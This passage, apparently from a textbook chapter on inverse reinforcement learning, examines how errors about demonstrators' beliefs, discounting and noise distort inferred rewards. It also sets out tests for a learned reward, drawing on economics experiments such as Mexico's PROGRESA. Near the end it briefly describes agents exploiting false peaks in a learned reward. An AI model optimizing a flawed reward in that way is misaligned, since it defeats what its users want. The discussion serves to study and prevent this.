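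The general formula shows where the error enters. Let $b$ be the transition law that the demonstrator believes in, $p$ the true one, and $V$ the values the demonstrator expects. The true reward is then

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)+V(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

An analyst who uses the same $V$ but puts $p$ in place of $b$ gets

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_b[V(s') \mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}_p[V(s') \mid s,a]\big).$$

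Each action receives a false bonus equal to the discounted difference between what the demonstrator expected from it and what it really leads to. At the junction, Right gets a bonus of 0.9 and Left a penalty of 0.9.

In this form the error would do no harm after the swap, because the agent would turn Right and reach G. But the state-only assumption rules out bonuses for turning, so the analyst has to explain the same behavior as a taste for B. The assumption that made the reward transfer when the traveler's beliefs were correct therefore makes this mistaken taste transfer here.

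### Rational expectations

Rational expectations is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Structural estimation aims to recover beliefs as well as preferences, but analysts commonly estimate the transition law from the records and assume that the decision maker knows it. The assumption is fairly safe for Harold Zurcher, who had years to learn how quickly his buses added miles, but much less safe for someone buying a first house.

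Beliefs can also be partly wrong. If a traveler thinks Left leads to G with probability $q$ and to B otherwise, the analyst infers $y=2q-1$. With $q=0.8$, the estimate is 0.6 instead of 1. The inferred preference has the wrong sign only if $q$ is below one half.

Even an estimate with the right sign can make an agent choose the wrong action. Suppose the city charges a toll worth 0.7 for turning left. The traveler is still better off going to G, by $0.9-0.7=0.2$. Under the estimated reward, going to G is worse by 0.16, so an agent acting for the traveler would usually turn Right.

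However, the same estimate correctly predicts that 37 percent of travelers will pay the toll, because they are still only 80 percent sure where Left leads. The analyst's errors about the travelers' beliefs and rewards cancel out as long as those beliefs stay the same and only a payoff changes by a known amount. If the city puts up a signpost instead, the share turning Left rises from 86 to 95 percent, but the analyst's model predicts no change because it assumes that everyone already knew the way.

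Professional tennis offers a good test of rational expectations because there is little doubt that the reward is winning. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong studied where top players aim their serves. A server who mixes directions in equilibrium should have the same chance of winning with each one, since otherwise the server could win more often by using the better direction more. They found clear evidence against this. They also computed the best serving strategy against particular opponents and found that most elite servers could win significantly more service games with it.

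Distorted beliefs about how well each serve works would explain these results, though other explanations are possible and the calculated gains assume that opponents would not adapt. An analyst who assumed correct beliefs and put no restrictions on the reward would instead have to conclude that players enjoy certain serves for their own sake. Tennis professionals have years of practice and learn the result of each serve within seconds, so there is little reason to expect more accurate beliefs from people who face a decision rarely and wait years for the outcome.

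### Behavior alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

It is difficult to infer both the demonstrator's reward and the demonstrator's mistakes from the same records. The traveler who turns Right 95.3 percent of the time is an example. Here are four explanations for this behavior, with what each predicts once the exits have been swapped and a new map is available.

| What the traveler wants | How the traveler chooses | Turns Right after the swap |
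|---|---|---|
| B | Reads the map correctly | 4.7% |
| G | Reads every map upside down | 4.7% |
| G | Always believes Right leads to G | 95.3% |
| Neither place in particular | Turns right out of habit | 95.3% |

Records from the swapped layout would rule out two of the explanations, but the remaining two imply different goals for the traveler. A traveler who wants B and reads maps correctly makes the same choices in both layouts as one who wants G and reads them upside down. An analyst who followed the earlier advice to record a second, very different environment would find $x=0$ and $y=-1$ again and become more confident in the wrong answer.

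One might still prefer the simplest explanation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this does not solve the problem. Any complete account of someone's preferences and biases implies their behavior, so a program that describes only the behavior need not be much longer than the account. A few more lines can turn this description into any of three explanations:

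- The person perfectly maximizes a reward for doing exactly what they do.
- The person perfectly minimizes the opposite reward.
- The person wants nothing and just follows the rule.

All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. The true explanation has to include the messy details of human psychology, so preferring simplicity gives no reason to choose it. The explanation in which the person maximizes a reward for their own behavior is the cloned policy written as a reward.

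People routinely work out what others want, so the theorem does not make the task hopeless. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people had little trouble allowing for one another's biases. But people bring a great deal of prior knowledge to the task, for instance that hardly anyone wants to be lost. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such knowledge cannot be derived from the recorded behavior and a preference for simplicity alone.

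In a 2017 blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned of a practical problem with inferring rewards from long-term plans, such as studying every night for an exam. If the records stop before the exam, or the model covers only the next few days, the student will appear to enjoy studying.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

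Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioral model are harmless for three common models. The first assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The second, the Boltzmann model, applies the softmax rule to the ordinary $Q$ values, as if the demonstrator expected to make no errors later. The third, the maximum causal entropy model, applies the rule to the $Q$ values from the soft Bellman equation. The two softmax models coincide at the junction because the demonstrator makes only one decision.

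Assuming unlimited data, the table shows which errors about the demonstrator each model can contain while the inferred reward still gives the right answer in the source environment.

| Assumed model | Right best policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No error tolerated | No guarantee, even without error |
| Boltzmann | Any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only the noise scale may be wrong |
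| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | Only the noise scale may be wrong |

If an analyst of the original, well-informed travelers assumes a noise scale of 1 instead of 0.3, the estimate of $y$ is 3.33 instead of 1, but G still ranks above B. The exaggeration matters only when the analyst compares the reward with something measured in other units. With the earlier toll of 0.5, for example, the model would predict that 92 percent of travelers still turn left, but only 79 percent do.

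The Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of errors as long as the best action remains the most common. It does not cover a demonstrator who usually gets something wrong, such as the traveler with the wrong map, who takes the best action least often, or a smoker who wants to quit but smokes most days.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law, apart from trivial cases. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in these would lead to similar rewards, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transition law can put the inferred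 reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. This distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, after removing differences that don't affect how policies rank.

For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping. For example, a commuter might be able to walk to work directly or through a park, with a reward that includes a bonus of 90 for entering the park and a penalty of 100 one step later for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so an analyst who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the reward contains them. If the commuter's discount factor is actually 0.91, the pair is worth $90-91=-1$, which may be enough to make the park a bad choice. A smaller error has the same effect if the bonus and penalty are larger. With a discount factor of 0.901, a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 also come to $-1$.

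For the transition law, they use rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right and slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives $-1$ for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so they fit the same behavior there. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward gives 1 for moving right and the second gives $-1$. An analyst who is wrong about which floor the demonstrator was on can therefore learn the opposite of the true reward.

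### How much the worst cases matter

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one pair of badly matched rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Some of these rewards are unlikely in practice, such as a commuter's bonus of 900 for entering a park and charge of 1,000 for leaving it. Restricting the set of possible rewards can remove such cases. For example, if only a single transition carries a reward, a wrong discount factor cannot change which policies are best. At the junction, an analyst who assumes a state-only reward and a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 makes only a small error, getting $y=0.947$ instead of 1.

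Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a similarly mixed conclusion in a 2022 paper on misspecified human models. They constructed tiny biases that cause huge errors in the inferred reward, but they also proved that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model if the likelihood is strongly log-concave. Skalse and Abate object that this condition is opaque and that nobody has shown that it holds in typical problems.

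Larger mistakes about discounting can lead to bad choices even when the rewards are ordinary. Suppose a person can have a payoff of 1 now or 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later payoff is worth only 0.70 today, so the person usually takes the smaller one. An analyst who knows the value of the immediate payoff but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later payoff is worth 0.77 when it arrives, instead of 2. An agent trained on this estimate would choose the smaller payoff even when both were available immediately.

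Mistakes of this size are plausible. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of behavioral research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient about short delays. Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor, and no constant factor would fit such a person exactly.

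### Why other bounds look more reassuring

In two papers on transfer between environments, a flawed demonstrator adds an error to the transfer guarantee, and the error is small if the demonstrator is nearly optimal. These results are compatible with the warnings above because the two papers make stronger assumptions and measure error differently.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the real demonstrator with an ideal one who follows the assumed model. The two must collect the same total reward to within $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ under every reward function the analyst considers possible, not only the true one, which is close to requiring that they behave alike. With $K$ source environments, the term $\hat\varepsilon$ in their earlier bound becomes $\hat\varepsilon+2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. The bound divides this by $\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$, where $\theta_2$ measures how different the source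 environments are. When the environments are similar, the bound therefore magnifies the demonstrator's departures from the model as well as sampling error. If $\theta_2$ is 10 degrees, it multiplies both by about 130.

Villin and colleagues require a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the demonstrator's behavior in every environment on the list. The added error is then proportional to the demonstrator's loss under the true reward in the worst of those environments. A small enough mismatch in the noise scale meets the single-reward requirement, because a wrong scale has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant. The added error then grows at most with the square of the mismatch.

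The 2024 theorems allow this kind of misspecification. Skalse and Abate proved that a softmax model is robust to a demonstrator's departures from it only if, for every possible true reward, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. Villin and colleagues assume a similar condition, but only for the demonstrator's actual reward.

How close the substitute reward must be depends on the noise scale and the length of a run. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, a run has 100 steps and the rewards have a total size of at most 1. With these settings, their condition allows a distance of only about 0.000005. Proofs often require stricter conditions than practice does, but this proof doesn't guarantee anything about the ordinary mistakes of human demonstrators.

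The substitute reward can also be far off, as in a variation on the junction. Suppose the roads are unreliable, so that Left leads to G 51 percent of the time and Right 49 percent. A traveler who swaps these two figures turns Right 51.5 percent of the time. The mistake lowers expected reward by only about 0.0005, so the traveler is nearly optimal. Yet an analyst who assumes that the traveler's beliefs are correct and that reward depends only on the state again finds $y=-1$. On reliable roads, an agent trained on that estimate loses 0.81, about 1,500 times as much as the traveler did.

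Neither bound covers this case. The substitute reward is the reverse of the true one, so it violates the condition of Villin and colleagues. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound gives no guarantee for transfer from a single unreliable layout to a very different one, and adding a second unreliable layout would leave the angle between the sources small. A demonstrator's near-optimal performance is weak evidence for the inferred reward if performance in the source hardly depends on what the demonstrator does.

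The two groups also count errors differently. If G is better than B by 0.01, the softmax rule predicts that 50.75 percent of travelers turn left. If B is better by the same amount, it predicts 49.25 percent. A slight change in behavior can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate count a reversal as the largest possible error, and they use this kind of example to explain why no continuous behavioral model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. But a traveler who goes to the wrong place loses at most 0.009, and the transfer bounds measure only that loss. The reversal matters to someone who wants to know what a person values, but it matters to someone who needs a policy that performs well only if the same preference could have much larger consequences in the target.

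### Known mistakes can be informative

A demonstrator's bias does less harm to reward inference when the analyst models it correctly. In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated demonstrators with many kinds of bias. When they treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than making no inference at all. But some biased demonstrators revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one would, provided the bias was modeled correctly.

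The junction example helps explain this. A perfectly rational traveler without noise always turns left, so the analyst learns only that Left is better, not by how much. If choices are noisy, the analyst can also infer the size of the difference. Known false beliefs can also help. Travelers with correct maps choose according to $x+0.9y$, and travelers known to hold their maps upside down choose according to $x-0.9y$. If both groups have the same tastes, their choices together determine $x$ and $y$, as records from a second layout would.

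This depends on knowing who holds which belief. The earlier traveler with the wrong map left the same kind of record, and the analyst drew the opposite conclusion from it. The analyst can sometimes ask people where they think a road leads, but their answers may not match the beliefs they act on.

### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known rewards

Another way to learn about a bias is to watch people in tasks where the reward is known. If someone offers the traveler 50 dollars to reach G and the traveler turns Right, the likely explanation is a false belief about the roads. The analyst can then account for that belief when inferring what the traveler wants on other days. Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier projects of this kind, including one by Reddy and colleagues (2018) that inferred people's beliefs about the dynamics. This approach does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann,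 because the known reward is information that ordinary recordings lack.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's whole planning process. One of their algorithms trains a neural network to predict a demonstrator's policy from a known reward. Given a policy with an unknown reward, it then searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce that policy. A second algorithm uses no known rewards and estimates the planner and the reward together, starting from a near-optimal planner. Skalse and Abate report that this research ran into significant practical difficulties, and it covered only small problems with a limited number of states.

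*Supervised Reward Inference* does not model how the demonstrator plans. Schwarzer and colleagues collect demonstrations from many tasks, along with the true reward of sample states in each task, and train a network to predict a state's reward directly from the demonstrations. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction approaches the average true reward across all tasks that could have produced the observed behavior.

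They tested this on a simulated robot arm with scripted demonstrators. A score of 1 means that the arm or object reached the goal, and 0 means that it ended no closer than it started. In one test, the demonstrator only gestured toward where an object should go, without picking it up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward, while ordinary imitation and adversarial IRL scored zero or less. The method also worked when the arm always reached for the mirror image of its goal, since a consistent reversal is easy to undo once it has been learned from the training data.

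A version of the method scored close to the maximum on the gridworld problems that Shah and colleagues used, for all six kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without added noise. It matched or beat their first algorithm in every case.

The main cost is the labeled data. The next table gives scores for demonstrations in which the arm circled around a wrong position.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
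|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labeled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labeled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In a simulator, researchers already have the labels because they wrote the reward. With human demonstrators, someone would have to know what people wanted in hundreds of tasks before the method could infer what they wanted in the next one. That may be feasible for simple instructions to a robot, but it is much harder for choices of career or medical treatment.

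Labels do not remove every ambiguity either. Suppose that, among the travelers in the training data who turn Right, 70 percent want B and 30 percent want G but have the wrong map. The network would learn that B is better by 0.4, which is correct on average but wrong for the 30 percent who want G.

The method's failures in the robot tests mostly occurred because the labeled states did not cover everywhere the new policy might go. The learned reward then sometimes had false peaks that the policy exploited, which is the optimization problem described in the previous section. The method also assumes that new demonstrators make the same mistakes as those in the training data. If the city puts up a signpost at the junction, most travelers who still turn Right want B, and a network trained on earlier travelers would underestimate how much they want it.

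## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

A learned reward can fit the source records perfectly and still be wrong, because of potential shaping, a demonstrator's false belief or an overestimate in a place nobody visited. Four tests catch different errors of this kind. An analyst has to plan the first before fitting anything, because it needs data not used to choose the reward.

### Hold out an environment

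New recordings from the source environment are not enough to test a learned reward, although engineers usually test a model on recordings they kept out of training. A common score is the log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual choice. Lower is better. The table shows the expected log loss at the junction for the true reward and for two rewards that fit the original layout equally well.

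| Reward | Original layout | Exits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half for turning, half for arriving | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| $\sigma\log\pi$ | 0.19 | 2.91 |

More trips in the original layout would not distinguish these rewards, but a few trips with the exits swapped would. After the swap, a traveler is 20 times as likely to turn Right under the true reward as under the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward, so three Right turns in a row favor the true reward by about 8,000 to 1. Every such comparison should also include a clone of the original policy, which here has a loss of 2.91 too. If a learned reward doesn't achieve a lower loss than the clone in the held-out environment, there is no evidence that it transfers better.

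The held-out environment should differ from the source in the same way the target does. A day with a toll on the Left road would not help here, since all three rewards predict that 79 percent of travelers will pay it. The travelers must also know about the change, or the clone would do better in the comparison.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

Economists have run this test on a large scale. In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group. Monthly payments increased with grade, from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 255 for a girl and 225 for a boy in ninth grade.

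*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) uses the experiment to test a structural model of family decisions. (The journal version is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).) In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on the control families and on the treatment families before the payments began, so no family in the estimation data had received a subsidy.

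School was free, so these data contained no variation in its price. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn. In a simplified version of their model, a family offered a school subsidy $b$ whose child could earn $w$ makes the same choice as an unsubsidized family whose child could earn $w-b$. They could therefore use differences in wages between families to estimate how a subsidy would change families' choices.

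The next table compares their predictions for 1998 with the attendance of the subsidized children. A model that copied the behavior of the unsubsidized families would predict the figures in the first column.

| Percent attending school | Control, actual | Subsidized, actual | Subsidized, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12 to 15 | 66.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Boys, 12 to 15 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
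| Girls, 13 to 15, behind in school, finished grade 6 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Boys, 13 to 15, behind in school, finished grade 6 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

For all children aged 12 to 15, the model's predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rates, while the clone's were off by 7.9 points for girls and 3.8 for boys. Some of the model's accuracy is luck, because with 223 girls and 262 boys, sampling error in the actual rates is about 3 points. For older children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the model's predictions were 7 to 8 points too high. The clone's errors were about as large for these girls and much smaller for these boys, although the groups were small.

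Attendance rates also hide an error in the predicted *effect* of the subsidy. Todd and Wolpin calculated the experimental effect in three ways and found increases of 7.9 to 11.5 percentage points for girls and 3.1 to 6.8 for boys. The model's predictions were close for girls (6.4 to 10.1) but too high for boys (7.7 to 10.8). It still predicted the attendance rate of subsidized boys accurately because it underestimated boys' attendance without the subsidy (68.8 percent in the control group, against an actual 72.5), and the two errors nearly canceled. Chance may explain part of the error in the predicted effect for boys, since the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls in a wider sample that included families with land.

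The subsidy adds a known amount to a family's payoff, and forecasts of such changes hardly depend on the potential in the estimated reward. The result therefore supports the model's estimate of how families weigh money against schooling. It provides little evidence about how well the model would forecast behavior under new dynamics, such as an exam that makes more children repeat a grade.

### When a good fit came with a bad forecast

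Other models have failed this kind of test. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, survey two decades of research that combines structural models with experiments. Choi (2018) fitted six versions of a model of work and welfare to the control group of an experiment in Minnesota, and some fit very well. The experiment let people keep more of their benefits when they worked. Hours of work fell substantially, but the models predicted a small fall or a rise.

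Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) studied how PROGRESA's payments affected food spending in Mexican cities. Their model predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they became richer, but the share went up. They suspect that paying the women changed who made the decisions. In households headed by single women, the estimates from before and after the program agreed. The model had treated each household as a single demonstrator with fixed preferences, and nothing in the earlier records showed that this was a mistake.

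When a government assigns people to two groups at random, the groups are alike on average, so a failed forecast suggests that the model is wrong. Without an experiment, researchers can hold out the environment that differs most from the rest. Keane and Wolpin (2007) held out Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower than in the states they used for estimation. A failed forecast is harder to interpret in this kind of test, because Texans may also have different preferences.

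Sometimes the new environment adds a payoff that researchers can't estimate from the old records, such as the embarrassment some people feel about being on welfare. Then it makes sense to fit the model to the people in the new program and predict the behavior of everyone else. For example, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) estimated a model on teachers in India whose pay depended on attendance, and it accurately predicted the attendance of teachers on flat pay.

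Holding out an environment sets aside data that could have narrowed down the reward. In *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) note that an ideal Bayesian statistician would use all the data for estimation. But real analysts revise their models until they fit, which makes the final fit look better than it should. Schorfheide and Wolpin show that holding out data can then be worthwhile. The held-out data protect against an inflated fit only if nobody uses the test results to revise the model. After the test, the analyst can estimate the reward again on all the data.

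### Train a new policy on the frozen reward

Many algorithms train a policy and a reward together. Good behavior from that policy is weak evidence that the reward is good, because by the end of training the reward only has to guide a policy that already behaves well. A stricter test is to discard the policy and use the frozen reward to train a new policy from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behavior. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so they could measure each policy against that reward. In one experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run. The researchers varied how long the original policy practiced between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons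 fixed. More practice made the original policy better but made new policies trained on the finished reward worse.

They suggest that after long practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the comparisons provided little information about how to rank the clumsy attempts that a new policy starts with.

A second experiment shows another cause of failure. An agent on a grid of 400 cells had to stay in the inner of two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward there, and it was sometimes higher than anywhere in the inner room. With a single neural network as the reward, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true scores near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.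 The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers solved for each new policy exactly, so a poor search can't explain these failures.

These were simple tasks, and on a smaller grid longer practice did no comparable harm. But the test is just as useful for rewards inferred from demonstrations. When Ni and colleagues retrained a policy on AIRL's reward, the policy failed even though the environment had not changed.

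An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can still run this test in the source environment, where the new policy should behave much like the demonstrator. If it doesn't, the engineer can score both with the learned reward. If the new policy scores higher but behaves worse, the problem is the learned reward. If it scores lower, the training algorithm failed to find a policy with a higher score. Results can vary between training runs, so the test needs more than one new policy.

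The $\sigma\log\pi$ reward would pass this test in the source environment, because its best policy is the recorded one. The engineer has to repeat the test in the held-out environment to reveal the reward's flaw.

### Solve the target problem under other assumptions

The available data may still leave several rewards possible. An analyst can compute what each one implies for the target environment and report the whole range. Suppose the exits are swapped in the target, so that Right now leads to G, and turning Right incurs a toll of 0.5. Every row of the next table fits the original records perfectly. The last four rows keep the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

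| Assumption | Travelers predicted to turn Right | Best action for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward, usual settings | 79% | Right |
| Half for turning, half for arriving | 16% | Left |
| $\sigma\log\pi$ reward | 1% | Left |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 | 79% | Right |
| Noise scale of 1 instead of 0.3 | 92% | Right |
| Travelers used to be only 80% sure where each road led, and are now certain | 97% | Right |
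| Travelers used to have the exits mixed up, and now know the layout | 1% | Left |

The forecasts in the table run from 1 to 97 percent, so reporting only the first row would be misleading. The discount factor makes no difference here because every road takes one step. If the road to G took five steps, changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise the first forecast from 57.5 to 68.5 percent. The noise scale changes the forecast but not the agent's best action, so an engineer who needs only the best action could ignore it here, but it matters to an economist forecasting behavior.

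The table also helps in deciding what data to collect next. Records from the swapped layout without a toll would rule out the second and third rows. They might not rule out the last row, since travelers who consistently read maps upside down would make the same choices as well-informed travelers with the opposite goal. Telling the two apart would require asking travelers where they think the roads go, or watching them in a task with a known reward.

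Changing the shape of the noise is a separate test from changing its scale. Christensen and Connault developed a method that searches over many possible noise distributions, keeps only those that fit the data, and reports the lowest and highest forecasts. In one of their numerical examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market. If the noise is normal, a tax reduces the chance of a monopoly from 75 percent to 14.3 percent. With other distributions that fit the data, the chance after the tax can be anywhere from 0 to 37.9 percent. The data and the rest of the model therefore imply that the chance falls by about half or more, but the 14.3 percent figure depends on assuming normal noise.

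In another example, a subsidy covers 10 percent of a firm's cost of entering a market. Under the standard noise distribution, the subsidy raises the chance of entry when demand is high from 93.6 percent to about 95 percent. Under other distributions that fit equally well, it could have no effect or make entry certain. So even when the payoff change is known, the forecast can depend heavily on the assumed noise distribution.

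Another way to vary the assumptions is to fit a different model to the same situation. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) also modeled PROGRESA, but in their model families decide on each child's schooling separately and don't choose how many children to have. Both teams asked what would happen if the government stopped paying for the early grades, which almost all children attend anyway, and used the money for larger payments in later grades. Both found that more older children would attend school. In their survey, Todd and Wolpin call the similarity perhaps surprising, given how much the models differ. Even so, agreement between models is reassuring only about the assumptions they don't share.

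### Measure how often the policy leaves the data

The last test measures how much of its time the new policy spends outside the support of the demonstrations. If $D$ is the set of state-action pairs in the records, and $d^\pi$ again counts policy $\pi$'s expected discounted visits to each pair, this share is

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{(s,a)\notin D}d^\pi(s,a).$$

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so an engineer needs to measure how far each state is from the nearest recorded one. The engineer can set a cutoff for this distance using demonstrations held out from training. If 1 percent of the states in those demonstrations lie beyond the cutoff and 30 percent of the policy's do, the policy is often relying on parts of the reward that the data barely constrain.

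The error in a policy's predicted value can be large even if the policy spends only a small share of its time outside the data. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy's discounted steps add up to 10, and 2 percent of them is 0.2. If the learned reward is too high by 1.25 per step outside the data, the policy's value is overstated by 0.25. The engineer should therefore also report how much of the predicted reward comes from outside the data. If most of it does, the policy depends on guesses even if it rarely leaves familiar states.

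Economists sometimes forecast how a person will respond to a new policy only if the data include someone who already faces the same choice. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a proposed benefit for mothers who don't work. Suppose the benefit is 80 dollars, and a woman has 100 dollars of other income and could earn 300 by working. Under the program, she would have 180 if she didn't work and 400 if she did. A woman with 180 of other income and a wage of 220 has the same choice today, so economists can use her behavior as the forecast. If nobody in the data has those amounts, they can't forecast the first woman's response this way, but they can report how many people the method leaves out.

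A reward can fail to transfer even when the agent stays inside the support. At the swapped junction, an agent trained on the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward usually goes to the wrong place, although its share outside the support is zero. The data contain both turns and both places, but not the new connection between them. Conversely, a policy may have to go outside the support to succeed, as when the disabled ant learned to crawl. A high share outside the support is a reason to collect demonstrations or human judgments in those states before relying on the reward there.

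### What a pass permits

The evidence needed depends on how the reward will be used. To predict what the demonstrators will do, the model only needs to forecast behavior well in a held-out environment like the target, with predictions that vary little under the remaining assumptions. The reward may include people's mistakes, as long as they will keep making them. Todd and Wolpin used their model to compare school subsidies that Mexico had not tried. One version paid nothing before sixth grade and 43 percent more from then on. The model predicted that this version would increase the gain in average schooling by about a quarter, at about the same cost. The government could check such a forecast against school attendance, which it can measure without the model.

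A developer who uses a learned reward to advise people needs evidence that it describes what they want, and accurate predictions of their behavior aren't enough. If travelers want to reach G but read their maps upside down and head for B, a reward that favors B will correctly predict their turns. A navigation app that used this reward would send them to B. The developer would need to ask people about their goals, or show them where each route ends and see which they choose. People can also reject bad advice if they can recognize it before it does harm.

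When an agent acts without supervision, nobody can reject its choices, and it searches for whatever scores highest. Its developer needs all four tests, evidence about people's goals, and a measure of success independent of the learned reward. Even after the reward passes, the developer still needs the safeguards for optimization, such as pessimism about unfamiliar states and small trials.

The earlier example of a third road to C, where the learned reward is too high, shows why. A learned reward that is correct for G and B predicts behavior in the original and swapped layouts as well as any model could, because no traveler in either layout can reach C. The reward passes the test, but an agent that maximizes it will go to C once the road opens.
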